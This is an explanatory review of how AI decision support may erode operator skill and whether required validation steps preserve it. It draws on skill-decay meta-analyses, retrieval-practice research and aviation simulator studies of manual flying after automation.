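# Deskilling from AI decision support, and whether required validation preserves operator skill

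## What are deskilling and required validation?

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person already had, through disuse while a machine does the work. Airlines and process plants worried about it long before modern AI. The worry has returned with AI decision support, systems that give a person a recommendation, an alert or an estimate but leave the decision to them. A common safeguard is required validation, a step in which the person must assess the AI's output before acting on it. Its obvious purpose is to stop errors, but it is harder to tell whether it also keeps the person able to do the task alone.

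In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a power station operator looks after an industrial generator. A monitoring system reads the generator's vibration, temperature and voltage, and one afternoon it displays a diagnosis of a failing bearing and an instruction to shut down within the hour. Site rules require the operator to confirm the diagnosis before a shutdown, so the operator glances at the trend chart and confirms it. Over two years this happens thirty times, and the system is right nearly every time. Then a network fault takes the monitoring system offline, the generator starts to shake, and the operator has to work out why from the gauges. The plant manager cannot tell from the thirty recorded confirmations whether the operator can diagnose the problem without the system.

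*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a laboratory version of this control room, in which participants ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had a panel that showed the root cause of a predicted failure before any alarm went off. Participants who agreed with the panel's suggestion had to acknowledge it before following the procedure. The other group had the same alarms and procedures but no suggestions, and worked through the procedure by hand.

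Operators sometimes have to work without the system, and few industrial organisations seem ready to do so for long. The IT Nerd (2026) reports, in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, on a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training body. Only 15% of respondents said their organisation could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. That figure covers whole organisations, so it presumably reflects staffing and equipment as well as skill, and it does not isolate any effect of AI.

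### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

Writers use "deskilling" in two senses and switch between them. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026), an opinion article on medical education, defines it first as a reduction in the skill that a task requires and then as the gradual erosion of a clinician's own reasoning. The first can happen without the second. Good monitoring may make the generator easier to run immediately, while the operator's skill is still intact. Once the monitoring goes offline, only the change in the operator matters. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on precision medicine, describes a common account of that change, in which a machine takes over the task, the clinician moves from doing it to supervising it, and the skill weakens for lack of repetition and correction.

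A trainee who joins the plant after the monitoring system arrived has no such skill to lose, but may never acquire one because the AI does the work that would have taught it. This is called never-skilling. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where trainees never practise producing a first list of possible diagnoses if the AI always produces it. *AI-induced deskilling in medicine*, a literature review, uses the term "upskilling inhibition" for the reduced opportunity to acquire skills.

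Mis-skilling is learning a wrong habit or rule from erroneous AI output. Suppose the monitoring system regularly labels a misaligned shaft as a worn bearing. An operator who has confirmed that label a dozen times may come to believe it and then make the same mistake with the system off. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, describe mis-skilling as a flawed competency that looks like genuine learning. This makes it hard to spot, because the operator feels sure and has an answer ready.

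*Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) lists deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling as risks of handing complex reasoning to AI. A deskilled operator needs a refresher, a never-skilled one needs the original training, and a mis-skilled one has something to unlearn. A single test with the AI off may not show which problem an operator has. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) proposes looking at relearning speed, because a skill that once existed should return quickly after re-exposure, while one that never formed should not. This prediction is derived from general memory research and has yet to be tested on clinicians who use AI. The paper also points out that seniority doesn't protect against never-skilling, since an experienced doctor can meet a rare presentation for the first time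 and have the AI resolve it before any learning takes place.

### What can pass for deskilling

An operator can misdiagnose or miss a fault without having lost any skill. One cause is automation bias, which occurs when people using an AI system follow its wrong advice, or miss a problem it failed to flag, because they rely on it. An operator who could diagnose the generator from the gauges may still accept a wrong diagnosis from the AI at the end of a long shift. Experiments that count how often this happens measure how well people catch the AI's errors, but don't measure how well they could diagnose faults without it.

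People also lose track of the current situation, which human-factors researchers call being "out of the loop". An operator who has spent the shift watching a computer run the plant may not know that the load dropped at two o'clock or that a cooling pump is out of service. If the AI fails at three, that operator will be slow and perhaps wrong because they lack information about that day's conditions. Reading the logs for ten minutes should fix this, but it would not restore a lost skill.

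Reduced effort is harder to separate from deskilling. The physician Grover discusses a colonoscopy study in which doctors' detection rate in procedures without AI fell after AI detection came into use. He notes that doctors may shift their gaze and search differently because they expect the system to mark anything suspicious. If so, they might still be able to search the old way but have stopped doing it. Commentators have called this deskilling, though it could be a change of habit. A fair test would involve switching the AI off, making sure everyone knows it is off, and giving people a reason to try hard. Even then, the two become harder to distinguish over time, because doctors who search less carefully for a year also lose a year of practice.

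### Why good results with the AI do not reveal unaided skill

Unaided performance is how well a person does the task with the AI switched off, and it is the measure of retained skill. Good results with the AI on do not establish good unaided performance, as simple arithmetic shows.

Let *a* be the share of the AI's diagnoses that are right, *c* the share of its wrong diagnoses that the operator catches and corrects, and *f* the share of its right diagnoses that the operator wrongly overrules. The share of final diagnoses that are right is then

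$$P = a(1-f) + (1-a)c$$

This formula does not include the operator's unaided accuracy. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the operator confirms everything, *c* and *f* are both 0 and the plant gets 95% of its diagnoses right, whether the operator working alone would get 90% right or 40%. A careful operator who catches four in five of the AI's errors and wrongly overrules one in a hundred of its correct diagnoses raises the result to about 98%. That is about three more correct diagnoses per hundred faults, and the difference shrinks as the AI improves.

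Skill surely affects *c* and *f* somewhat. (The sensitivity index, d′, combines rates of this kind into one measure of how well someone tells errors from non-errors.) But noticing that a displayed diagnosis conflicts with a gauge is a different task from working out the diagnosis from the gauges, and a person might lose one ability while keeping the other. Greengrass makes the related point that two clinicians can reach the same decision with the same AI while doing very different amounts of their own thinking. An evaluation that scores only the decision would rate them equal.

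### The forms of required validation

Organisations mean very different things when they say that a human validates the output. The forms of validation below are ordered from least work to most, assuming the operator does each one honestly.

The lightest form of required validation is confirmation, in which the operator sees the diagnosis and accepts or rejects it, as participants did in the formaldehyde simulator. The operator may think carefully before confirming, but the log looks the same either way. A sign-off without any independent assessment is nominal approval, and a rule that requires only confirmation cannot prevent it.

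A stricter rule makes the operator give a reason, such as "bearing wear, because vibration has risen steadily at constant load". The operator then at least has to look at the data, unless the system displays its own explanation, which the operator can copy. Greengrass warns that an AI-generated rationale is another output that needs checking. Good written reasoning also doesn't prove that the person who signed it did the reasoning. Tsim and colleagues cite a second-year resident whose AI-generated note was flawless but who struggled to explain the thinking behind it when asked.

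Checking against independent evidence requires the operator to gather information from outside the AI system. In the generator case, that could mean holding a separate vibration sensor to the housing, feeling for heat, or taking a voltage reading. The operator needs enough diagnostic knowledge to know which readings would count against a failing bearing. But the AI has already supplied that hypothesis, so the operator tests only one possible cause and never has to come up with the list of candidates, as they must when the system is down.

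The most demanding form is the decide-first step, in which the operator records a judgement before seeing the AI's. It is a type of cognitive forcing, a family of designs that make the user think before accepting advice, for example by delaying it. The Association of American Medical Colleges reports similar guidance from medical educators, that students should use their brain first and check the AI second. In the system that Greengrass proposes, a clinician facing a difficult case would be invited to enter the possible diagnoses, the findings that would separate them and a level of confidence before the AI's own list appears. This step is not strictly required, because a clinician who enters nothing still gets the AI's list.

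Deciding first is the only one of these forms in which the operator does the whole diagnosis unaided every time. It is also slow, which matters a lot when a machine is vibrating badly enough to destroy itself, and a hurried operator can satisfy it with a token guess. The ranking is by how much work each form demands, which may not match how much benefit it brings.

### What a validation step might achieve

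If a required validation step works, it could be catching an error now, keeping the operator's attention on the task, or preserving skill for later. Evaluators can measure error-catching by counting how many wrong outputs the operator stops. They can measure attention by interrupting the operator to ask what state the plant is in, and skill by switching the AI off some months later and seeing how well the operator does.

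A step can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a second sensor shows normal vibration, the operator can reject the AI's bearing diagnosis by comparing two numbers, which avoids a needless shutdown but gives no one practice at diagnosis. If the AI makes no mistakes all year, a decide-first rule catches no errors and looks like wasted time on that measure, even though the operator has diagnosed every fault unaided.

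Attention is easy to confuse with skill because both concern an engaged operator. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses splitting control between person and computer, instead of giving a task wholly to one of them, so that the operator stays involved. The benefits it describes are better awareness of the situation and fewer out-of-the-loop problems. These benefits concern what the operator knows during the shift, but an operator who keeps track of every step the AI takes may still be unable to take those steps alone. Greengrass's caution that people can verify ritualistically and detect nothing applies to all three purposes.

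### The claim in official guidance

Official advice for industry does not separate these purposes. On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published voluntary guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre led the writing.

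CISA and its partner agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need during AI failures and outages. They list this separately from the risk that staff misread AI outputs. For both risks, they mainly recommend training. They advise owners to teach teams to interpret and validate AI outputs while maintaining their operational competencies, for example by using alternative sensors such as human senses, vibration and temperature sensors, and voltage readings. They also say teams should know what to do when an output is invalid.

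This is validation against independent evidence, and it is a sensible way to catch errors. It could also help preserve some manual skill, since reading a vibration sensor is part of diagnosing a generator by hand. But it gives operators no practice in coming up with the diagnosis themselves or in running the plant afterward.

In Section 4.1 of the guidance, on monitoring and oversight, the agencies go further and ask owners to involve operators and engineers in decisions, especially critical ones. If an AI only makes recommendations, owners can feed these into their existing procedure for approving changes. If an AI is actively updating control logic, they should add points at which a human can intervene, using safety thresholds, alternative sensor output or changes of state. The section doesn't specify how much work the human must do, so a plant could comply by adding a confirm button. The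 agencies also say that "oversight also maintains human training, which is critical in an emergency", but they give no evidence for this benefit. The claim may well be true if operators have to do part of the diagnosis themselves, but it is much less plausible if they only click to confirm.

The monitoring that section 4.1 recommends would not show whether operators keep their skills either. For a predictive-maintenance system, the agencies suggest dashboards, detection of outliers in the AI's predictions, a log of its inputs and outputs, regular security testing, and performance indicators for the AI's effectiveness. These all track the AI, and section 4.1 includes no check of what operators can do with it off. Yet elsewhere the agencies tell owners to make sure that AI-enabled processes can revert to traditional automation or to manual operation, which assumes staff can still operate manually.

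The guidance includes a fictional example of a generator much like the one above. The AI should detect failures 30 days ahead, and the project succeeds if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and overall equipment effectiveness improves by 10%. A plant could meet all three targets even if its crew could no longer diagnose the generator without the AI.

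## How does relying on AI advice weaken a skill?

A crew can lose the ability to diagnose generator faults without anyone making a careless decision. The usual explanation is that the AI displays its diagnosis before the operator has thought of one, so the operator stops making diagnoses and no longer has mistakes to learn from. Without practice or correction the skill fades, and nobody notices because the AI is mostly right and the plant's results stay good.

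Psychologists have plenty of evidence that unused skills fade and that producing an answer strengthens memory. They have much less evidence about experienced people who work with AI every day but still see every case and may still think about it.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained how automation can weaken operators' skill, mainly in process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much of their work as possible and leaves them the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill that operators built up by doing the work the designer automated.

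When experienced operators manually move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. Beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may control the plant like a beginner. When the output swings, that operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong. Operators also tend to take over when something has already broken, so they need more skill than they would for ordinary running.

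She gives two reasons to expect the same decline in diagnosis. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and her example is a school subject that someone passed an exam in and then forgot about. This kind of knowledge also develops only through use, with feedback on whether it worked, so classroom teaching can't replace practice. She reports a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

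"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) is mostly about machines that act by themselves, but one passage covers computers that only advise. An operator who follows advice reacts more slowly than one who works out the steps, Bainbridge writes, and "is getting no practice in being 'intelligent'". If she is right, leaving the final decision to a person does not protect the skill. She also doubts that making operators log readings, as plants already did, keeps them attentive, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators can likewise press a confirm button without checking the advice.

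Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation may need the most operator training, because its operators so rarely have anything to do. The same would apply to a very accurate AI. Some operators apparently want the practice. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the crew from switching the process to manual.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper that reasons from earlier studies. It doesn't measure skill loss, so a plant manager can't use it to judge whether the loss becomes a concern after a month or after five years.

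### How fast unused skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 178 results from studies that trained people, left them without practice for a while and tested them again. Overall, average scores fell by 0.95 standard deviations between the end of training and the later test. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after the gap did worse than about 83% of people had done at the end of training.

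*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) later repeated the analysis on studies from the same period, but included only skills that involve movement. The number of results behind each figure is in brackets.

| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, accuracy of movement skills |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 0.02 (3) | counted in the next row |
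| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| Over 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

Neither column falls steadily, presumably in large part because each interval compares different tasks and people. The figures for the longest gaps, which matter most for a plant, rest on a handful of results. In their summary, Arthur and colleagues give the loss after a year as −1.4 and interpret it as performing at less than 92% of the earlier level. But −1.4 is an effect size in standard deviations, which can't show a percentage of earlier performance. A loss of that size would put the average person below about 92% of the original scores, which is much worse.

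Performance fell by 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks, such as problem solving and decision making, and by 0.75 on physical tasks. Accuracy fell by 1.00 and speed by 0.32. Fault diagnosis is cognitive work judged by accuracy, so it looks vulnerable on both counts. These two findings overlap, though, because 95 of the 109 cognitive results measured accuracy.

People also lost far more skill when they were later tested under conditions different from their training (−2.07, against −0.94 under similar conditions). The larger figure is based on only four results, but it is worrying for an operator who is used to an AI panel and must suddenly work from gauges.

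Other reviews disagree about the size of the loss. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results, found an overall effect of only −0.38 and no clear linear relation with time. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal version of Tatel's work, used 1,344 effect sizes and included studies with longer gaps. It estimates that people lose half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months without using the skill, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. These estimates again cover only skills with a movement component, so they exclude diagnosing a fault from a screen.

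These rates do not transfer directly to an operator who uses AI. In most of the studies, people learned something new and then stopped completely, whereas a plant operator may have twenty years of practice. In addition, 88% of the results that Arthur and colleagues analysed came from laboratories. Earlier reviewers considered practice beyond basic proficiency the best protection against forgetting, although Arthur and colleagues had too little data to confirm this. Tatel found that accuracy declined more slowly when people had occasional chances to perform the task. An experienced operator who still handles some faults alone should therefore lose skill more slowly than the people in these studies did on average.

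Reading the AI's diagnosis may not count as using the skill. Arthur and colleagues excluded studies in which people mentally rehearsed a task during the gap, because they regarded rehearsal as practice. By that standard, an operator who silently works out the fault before looking at the AI's diagnosis is practising, but one who only reads the diagnosis probably is not.

### Producing an answer versus reading one

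Research on retrieval practice supports this distinction by showing that producing an answer strengthens memory more than rereading it. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had students study prose passages. Some then took tests in which they recalled as much as they could, without feedback, while others spent the same number of sessions rereading. Students took the final test five minutes, two days or a week later.

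Students who read a passage in one session and took tests on it in the next three remembered 61% of it a week later, compared with 40% for students who only read it, according to *Repeated test-taking better for retention than repeated studying, research shows*, a news article from the researchers' university, WashU. The students who only read went through the passage about 14 times and the tested students only 3.4 times, so extra reading did not make up for less recall practice.

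An operator who reads one correct diagnosis after another is much like the students who reread. The comparison is limited, because recalling a passage is simpler than working out why a machine is shaking, and remembering new material for a week is very different from keeping an old skill for years. The tests also gave no feedback. Students who had just read the text could do without it, but an operator who keeps making the same wrong diagnosis needs correction. *Repeated retrieval during learning is the key to long-term retention* (Karpicke and Roediger, 2007) reports that people who learned word lists did best a week later if they alternated between studying and testing themselves. This resembles making a diagnosis and then looking at the AI's.

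Skipping the attempt is a form of cognitive offloading, which means leaving mental work to a tool, as when someone keeps a shopping list instead of memorising it. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a proposal for testing what people can do after using AI to check claims, Trattner (2026) points out that offloading saves time and effort but can also change how much people search, remember and reason for themselves. It is often worthwhile. An operator who leaves the diagnosis to the AI can spend the time planning a safe shutdown, and is worse off only if the AI is one day unavailable or wrong.

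In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) suggest that people who use AI may lose skill faster without realising it. Their paper is theoretical, and they note how little research exists on what AI assistants do to users' cognitive skills. Unnoticed decline is plausible because the most obvious sign of a fading skill is a run of mistakes, and the AI prevents most of those.

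### Forty faults a month

Suppose an operator diagnoses 40 faults a month without help and gets 80% of them right. Maintenance staff open the machine each time and report the real cause, so the operator gets about eight corrections a month. Then the plant installs an AI that is right 95% of the time, and the operator stops making unaided diagnoses. The operator still sees 40 faults and receives 40 repair reports a month, but the reports now correct about two of the AI's diagnoses and none of the operator's own.

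A manager who counts the faults an operator has handled would see no change in experience. What a validation rule restores depends on the work it demands, assuming that the operator does it honestly for every fault:

| Rule | Unaided diagnoses a month | What the operator practises |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the AI's diagnosis | 0 | Possibly nothing |
| Give a reason for accepting it | 0 | Linking the data to a diagnosis already on the screen |
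| Check it against independent evidence | 0 | Taking readings and testing one possible cause |
| Decide before seeing it | 40 | The whole diagnosis, with about eight corrections |

Operators who give reasons and check evidence practice parts of the skill, but they do not practice coming up with the answer, which Bainbridge and the memory experiments suggest is the step most at risk.

The last row is also optimistic, because plants usually require validation before high-stakes actions, and perhaps only four of the 40 faults would justify a shutdown. A decide-first rule limited to those would restore four attempts a month and leave the other 36 faults to the AI. That is sensible if safety is the only aim. To preserve skill, the plant might do better to apply the rule to a random selection of ordinary faults, where a slow or wrong first guess does little harm.

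Operators who make a decision themselves and then check the computer's advice can perform worse than they would without the computer. Bainbridge mentions a study in which this happened because the checking added to their workload.

### When the AI teaches

AI can also improve a skill. If the operator blames a bearing and the AI points to a loose mounting bolt, the operator learns to check the bolts. The correction arrives within seconds, while the readings are still on the screen, whereas a repair report might take weeks.

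How far the operator should trust such a correction depends on who is more likely to be wrong. With *a* again as the AI's accuracy, let *u* be the operator's unaided accuracy, and suppose they make their errors independently. When exactly one of them is right, the chance that it is the AI is

$$\frac{a(1-u)}{a(1-u)+u(1-a)}$$

With the AI at 95% and the operator at 80%, this comes to about 83%. In a month of 40 faults, the AI would correct the operator rightly about eight times and contradict a correct diagnosis about twice. For a trainee who is right 60% of the time the figure is 93%, which makes the AI a good teacher. For an expert who is also right 95% of the time it is 50%, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which of them made the mistake. The expert has to wait for the repair report. (In practice a hard fault is often hard for both of them, so the errors won't be fully independent.)

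*When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar from interviews with 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used computer-aided detection (CADe), AI that marks suspected polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. Early-career doctors welcomed it as an extra pair of eyes and often responded to every alert. Mid-career doctors mostly searched for themselves and used the AI as a backup. Late-career doctors said it rarely found polyps they had missed and its false alarms distracted them, and most stopped using it.

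Using the AI as a safety net should be good for a doctor's skill, because the doctor keeps searching and gets feedback on what they missed. Barkun and colleagues worry that heavy reliance on AI may displace younger doctors' own pattern recognition. They call their findings preliminary and did not test anyone's skill.

Teaching can also hinder people. Greengrass describes the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners becomes redundant or disruptive once they have a working understanding of the problem. A senior operator may therefore need no help with bearings but a lot of help with a fault in a newly installed control unit.

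The experiments that Trattner reviews have mixed results. Karny and colleagues found that assistance helped people during a decision task that changed as they worked, but detected neither a loss of skill nor any learning afterwards. Buçinca and colleagues used an exercise-recommendation task to compare one-sided explanations with contrastive ones, which set the AI's choice against an alternative. People who had seen the contrastive explanations did better on their own immediately afterwards. This result gives some support to teaching people by pointing out what they overlooked, though an immediate test can't show that the learning lasts.

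Whether the AI or the operator answers first probably matters most. If the AI answers first, the operator's skill should fade, and it should fade fastest in someone who learned it recently, rarely works alone and gets no other feedback. The AI can improve the operator's skill if the operator answers first, the AI is clearly more accurate than the operator on that kind of fault, and it shows which evidence the operator overlooked. The operator will also learn the AI's errors unless an outside source, such as repair reports, corrects them.

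AI advice can improve some of a person's skills while weakening others. Someone who sees a particular seal failure twice in a career may learn more about it from the AI's explanation than from either event. Over the same years, that person could get steadily worse at diagnosing worn bearings because the AI always identifies them before anyone has to think about them.

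## What happened to skill in aviation and other automated work before modern AI?

Airlines have automated their pilots' work for decades and can test pilots in simulators, so aviation has some of the best evidence on how well experienced people perform when they go back to doing a task by hand. Pilots mostly kept their ability to steer an aircraft but had more trouble keeping track of the route and dealing with instrument failures. Those who had flown by hand recently tended to do better, and long experience did little to make up for a lack of recent practice.

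Most of these studies tested each pilot only once, so they compare pilots with one another and don't track anyone's skill over time. A flight-planning experiment did follow the same people, but they were students. Outside aviation, an accounting firm withdrew its software and found that its accountants could no longer do the work.

### Steering, navigating and diagnosing without automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows the route and sets up each new leg. For steering, the autopilot moves the controls, while the flight director shows the pilot which movements to make.

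Steering held up fairly well. As they approached the airport area, pilots left their assigned course at most once in 48 attempts, with or without the autopilot. They missed 4 of 48 speed assignments on autopilot and 11 and 7 of 48 in the two hand-flown conditions, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Only two of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

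In the navigation test, the pilots had to find their way by radio beacon, without the flight management computer. All of them had learned to do this in training, but none still practised it. Nearly all could tune a beacon and fly to it, so they hadn't forgotten how the equipment worked. They made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. Four failed to set the final approach course, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of the errors the researchers counted.

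The last part of the experiment is the closest to AI advice. A 747 has an alerting system that monitors the instruments, identifies failures and recommends what to do about many of them. Casner and colleagues turned off its warnings without telling the pilots, then introduced three failures:

| Failure | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
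| Altimeter lags | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator is skewed | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings are false | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't deal with it in time. All five who failed to check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who checked. When the airspeed readings failed, most pilots responded to the stall warning by lowering the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling failures did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures.

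They conclude that hand-eye skills survive automation better than cognitive ones. In support, they describe a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots had kept most of their control skills, but their cognitive skills, such as recalling procedures, had deteriorated significantly.

The 747 results are weaker evidence by themselves. Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, and the study had no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by beacon. Some of the errors may just reflect a hard exercise at an unfamiliar airport. The pilots also made many steering errors when they were busy. In one of the hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments while climbing away from an abandoned landing, the same rate at which they flew the wrong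 heading in the navigation test. Part of the gap between the two skills may also come from a difference in practice, since 11 of the 16 pilots sometimes practised with the autopilot off and none practised with beacons.

These pilots also worked under a form of required validation. Standard procedure expects crews to back up the computer's descent point with an informal calculation and to compare a new course with the chart. Crews that did this faithfully would regularly practice parts of navigation. Casner and colleagues suspect that some pilots don't actively follow the navigation while the computer handles it. In the simulator, they asked pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 is perfect). This fits the idea that active checking preserves skill. But the distraction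 itself may have caused errors that day, and the researchers did not measure how carefully anyone checked the computer on ordinary flights.

### Recent practice and total experience

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fares airline. He and his colleagues published the work as a journal article in 2010. The pilots flew a simulator approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic thrust. Low cloud then forced them to abandon the landing. An examiner rated the handling skills of 78% of the pilots as desirable and those of the other 22% as weaker but tolerable.

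Total flying hours did not correlate significantly with any measure of performance. Pilots who had flown more manual approaches in the past month held their airspeed more steadily during the approach. After Ebbatson controlled for total hours, the correlation between recent practice and variation in speed was −0.44. On average, the pilots in the study had flown three manual approaches that month, and some had flown none.

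Ebbatson concludes that recent manual flying matters more than manual flying over a whole career, but his statistics support this less strongly than they appear to. He reports twelve significant correlations with recent practice and six with career hours in less automated aircraft. The test for recent practice seems to have been more lenient. A correlation of −0.38 among 46 pilots has a p-value of 0.005 in the results for recent practice and 0.010 in those for career hours. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least that strong if there were no real relationship.) If the p-values for recent practice are doubled to match, only five of its twelve correlations remain significant, including the one with steady airspeed. Career hours in less automated aircraft were related only to how pilots moved the controls, not to how closely the aircraft kept to its path or speed.

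The direction of causation is also uncertain. Pilots can often choose whether to turn the autopilot off, and confident, skilled pilots may do so more often. Comparing pilots whose schedules give them different amounts of practice reduces this problem. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers at a major European airline. The captains averaged about 15,000 flying hours and the first officers about 3,400, but in the previous 30 days the captains had averaged only 3.4 landings and the first officers 16.6.

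Each pilot had to land by hand after the autopilot failed late in a simulated flight. Seven of the 27 captains strayed outside the limits that pilots must meet for their licence, compared with two of the 30 first officers. The captains' typical deviation from the ideal path was also more than twice as large. The airline scheduled nearly all the pilots for the test as part of their duties, which avoids the bias of the most capable pilots volunteering. However, the captains were about 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

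In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots in four equal groups of captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets, which let them separate the effect of rank from that of fleet. Fleet was the strongest predictor of performance, and the long-haul pilots flew less accurately. They conclude that recent flight practice predicts fine hand-flying significantly better than total flying hours, hours on the same type of aircraft or time since flight school.

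This is good evidence that experienced pilots need recent practice, but it comes from comparing different people at one time. It also doesn't isolate automation, since long-haul pilots land less often whatever equipment they use. A 1995 study by Veillette, which Haslbeck and colleagues summarise, did compare pilots by their experience of automation. Those used to automated aircraft strayed further from the ideal flight path.

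Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. They performed below the standard for an airline transport pilot certificate. Airline pilots have to meet that standard to qualify, so the result suggests that their skills had declined, though Gillen had no earlier scores from the same pilots for comparison. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, the pilots also rated their own skills higher than their performance justified.

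Some evidence suggests that automation did not weaken pilots' manual flying skill. In *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, Puentes examined voluntary incident reports about unstable approaches flown by hand and found no significant difference between pilots of traditional aircraft and pilots of aircraft with advanced flight decks. But incident reports are a rough measure of skill, because they leave out approaches that went well and depend on pilots choosing to report the ones that didn't.

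### Lost skill or lost awareness

A pilot who flies badly when the automation fails may have lost skill, or may only have lost track of what the aircraft and its automation were doing (being "out of the loop"). *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), which models how organisations keep people able to check automated work, cites a 1995 study by Endsley and Kiris for this distinction.

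The simulator studies differ in how well they separate the two. Ebbatson told his pilots beforehand that they would have no automation and held the simulated aircraft in position until they were ready. His results should therefore mostly reflect skill. Haslbeck and colleagues had the autopilot fail during the flight, so some of their pilots may also have needed time to catch up. In the 747 failure tests, the pilots didn't know that the alerting system was off. They may have waited for a warning that never came, which would be automation bias even if they still knew how to diagnose the failure.

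Automating only part of a task, as in the 1999 paper on levels of automation, should help an operator in the first minutes after a failure. It could also protect skill if operators still did the hardest part of the diagnosis, but it would do little if they handled only the routine readings. To find out, researchers would have to test people who had worked this way for years, with the system off and after time to catch up on the situation.

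### A flight-planning experiment

Volz's (2018) master's thesis at Iowa State University, *Cognitive skill degradation*, examined flight planning, mental work that pilots increasingly leave to software. She first interviewed six pilots about how they plan. They liked using software for exact calculations but said a good pilot also makes a rough estimate to check whether the computer's answer is plausible. They thought pilots learn to estimate, and to notice when something looks wrong, by doing the calculations themselves. If so, software that does all the calculations could gradually weaken a pilot's ability to check it.

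Volz then ran an experiment with students who had never planned a flight. They learned to calculate headings, speeds, distances and fuel with a circular slide rule, and training continued until they got every question right on a practice test. She randomly assigned them to three groups and tested them five times, two weeks apart. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last trials, and only the three trials in between differed. Of the 59 students who started, 46 finished:

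| Method in the middle three trials | Students | Correct in trial 1 | Correct in trial 5 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand each time | 18 | 70% | 50% | −20 |
| Software, by hand, software | 12 | 83% | 47% | −36 |
| Software each time | 16 | 77% | 37% | −40 |

The students who used software every time lost twice as much skill as those who always worked by hand. This was the only significant difference in decline between groups, and it was barely significant (p = 0.045). The students who used software every time also found the final trial harder work than the first, while those who always worked by hand did not.

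The results were less clear for students who alternated between software and hand calculation. They started 13 points ahead of the students who always worked by hand but finished three points behind them, losing almost as much as the software group. The experiment had 12 students, too few to show whether alternating protects skill.

Unlike the one-off pilot tests, this experiment measured change in the same people and controlled how much they used automation. One limit is that the students had only just learned the skill, so they had much less practice to draw on than a pilot with years of experience. Another is that they received no feedback after any trial, which may explain why even those who always worked by hand got worse at the second trial and did not improve afterwards.

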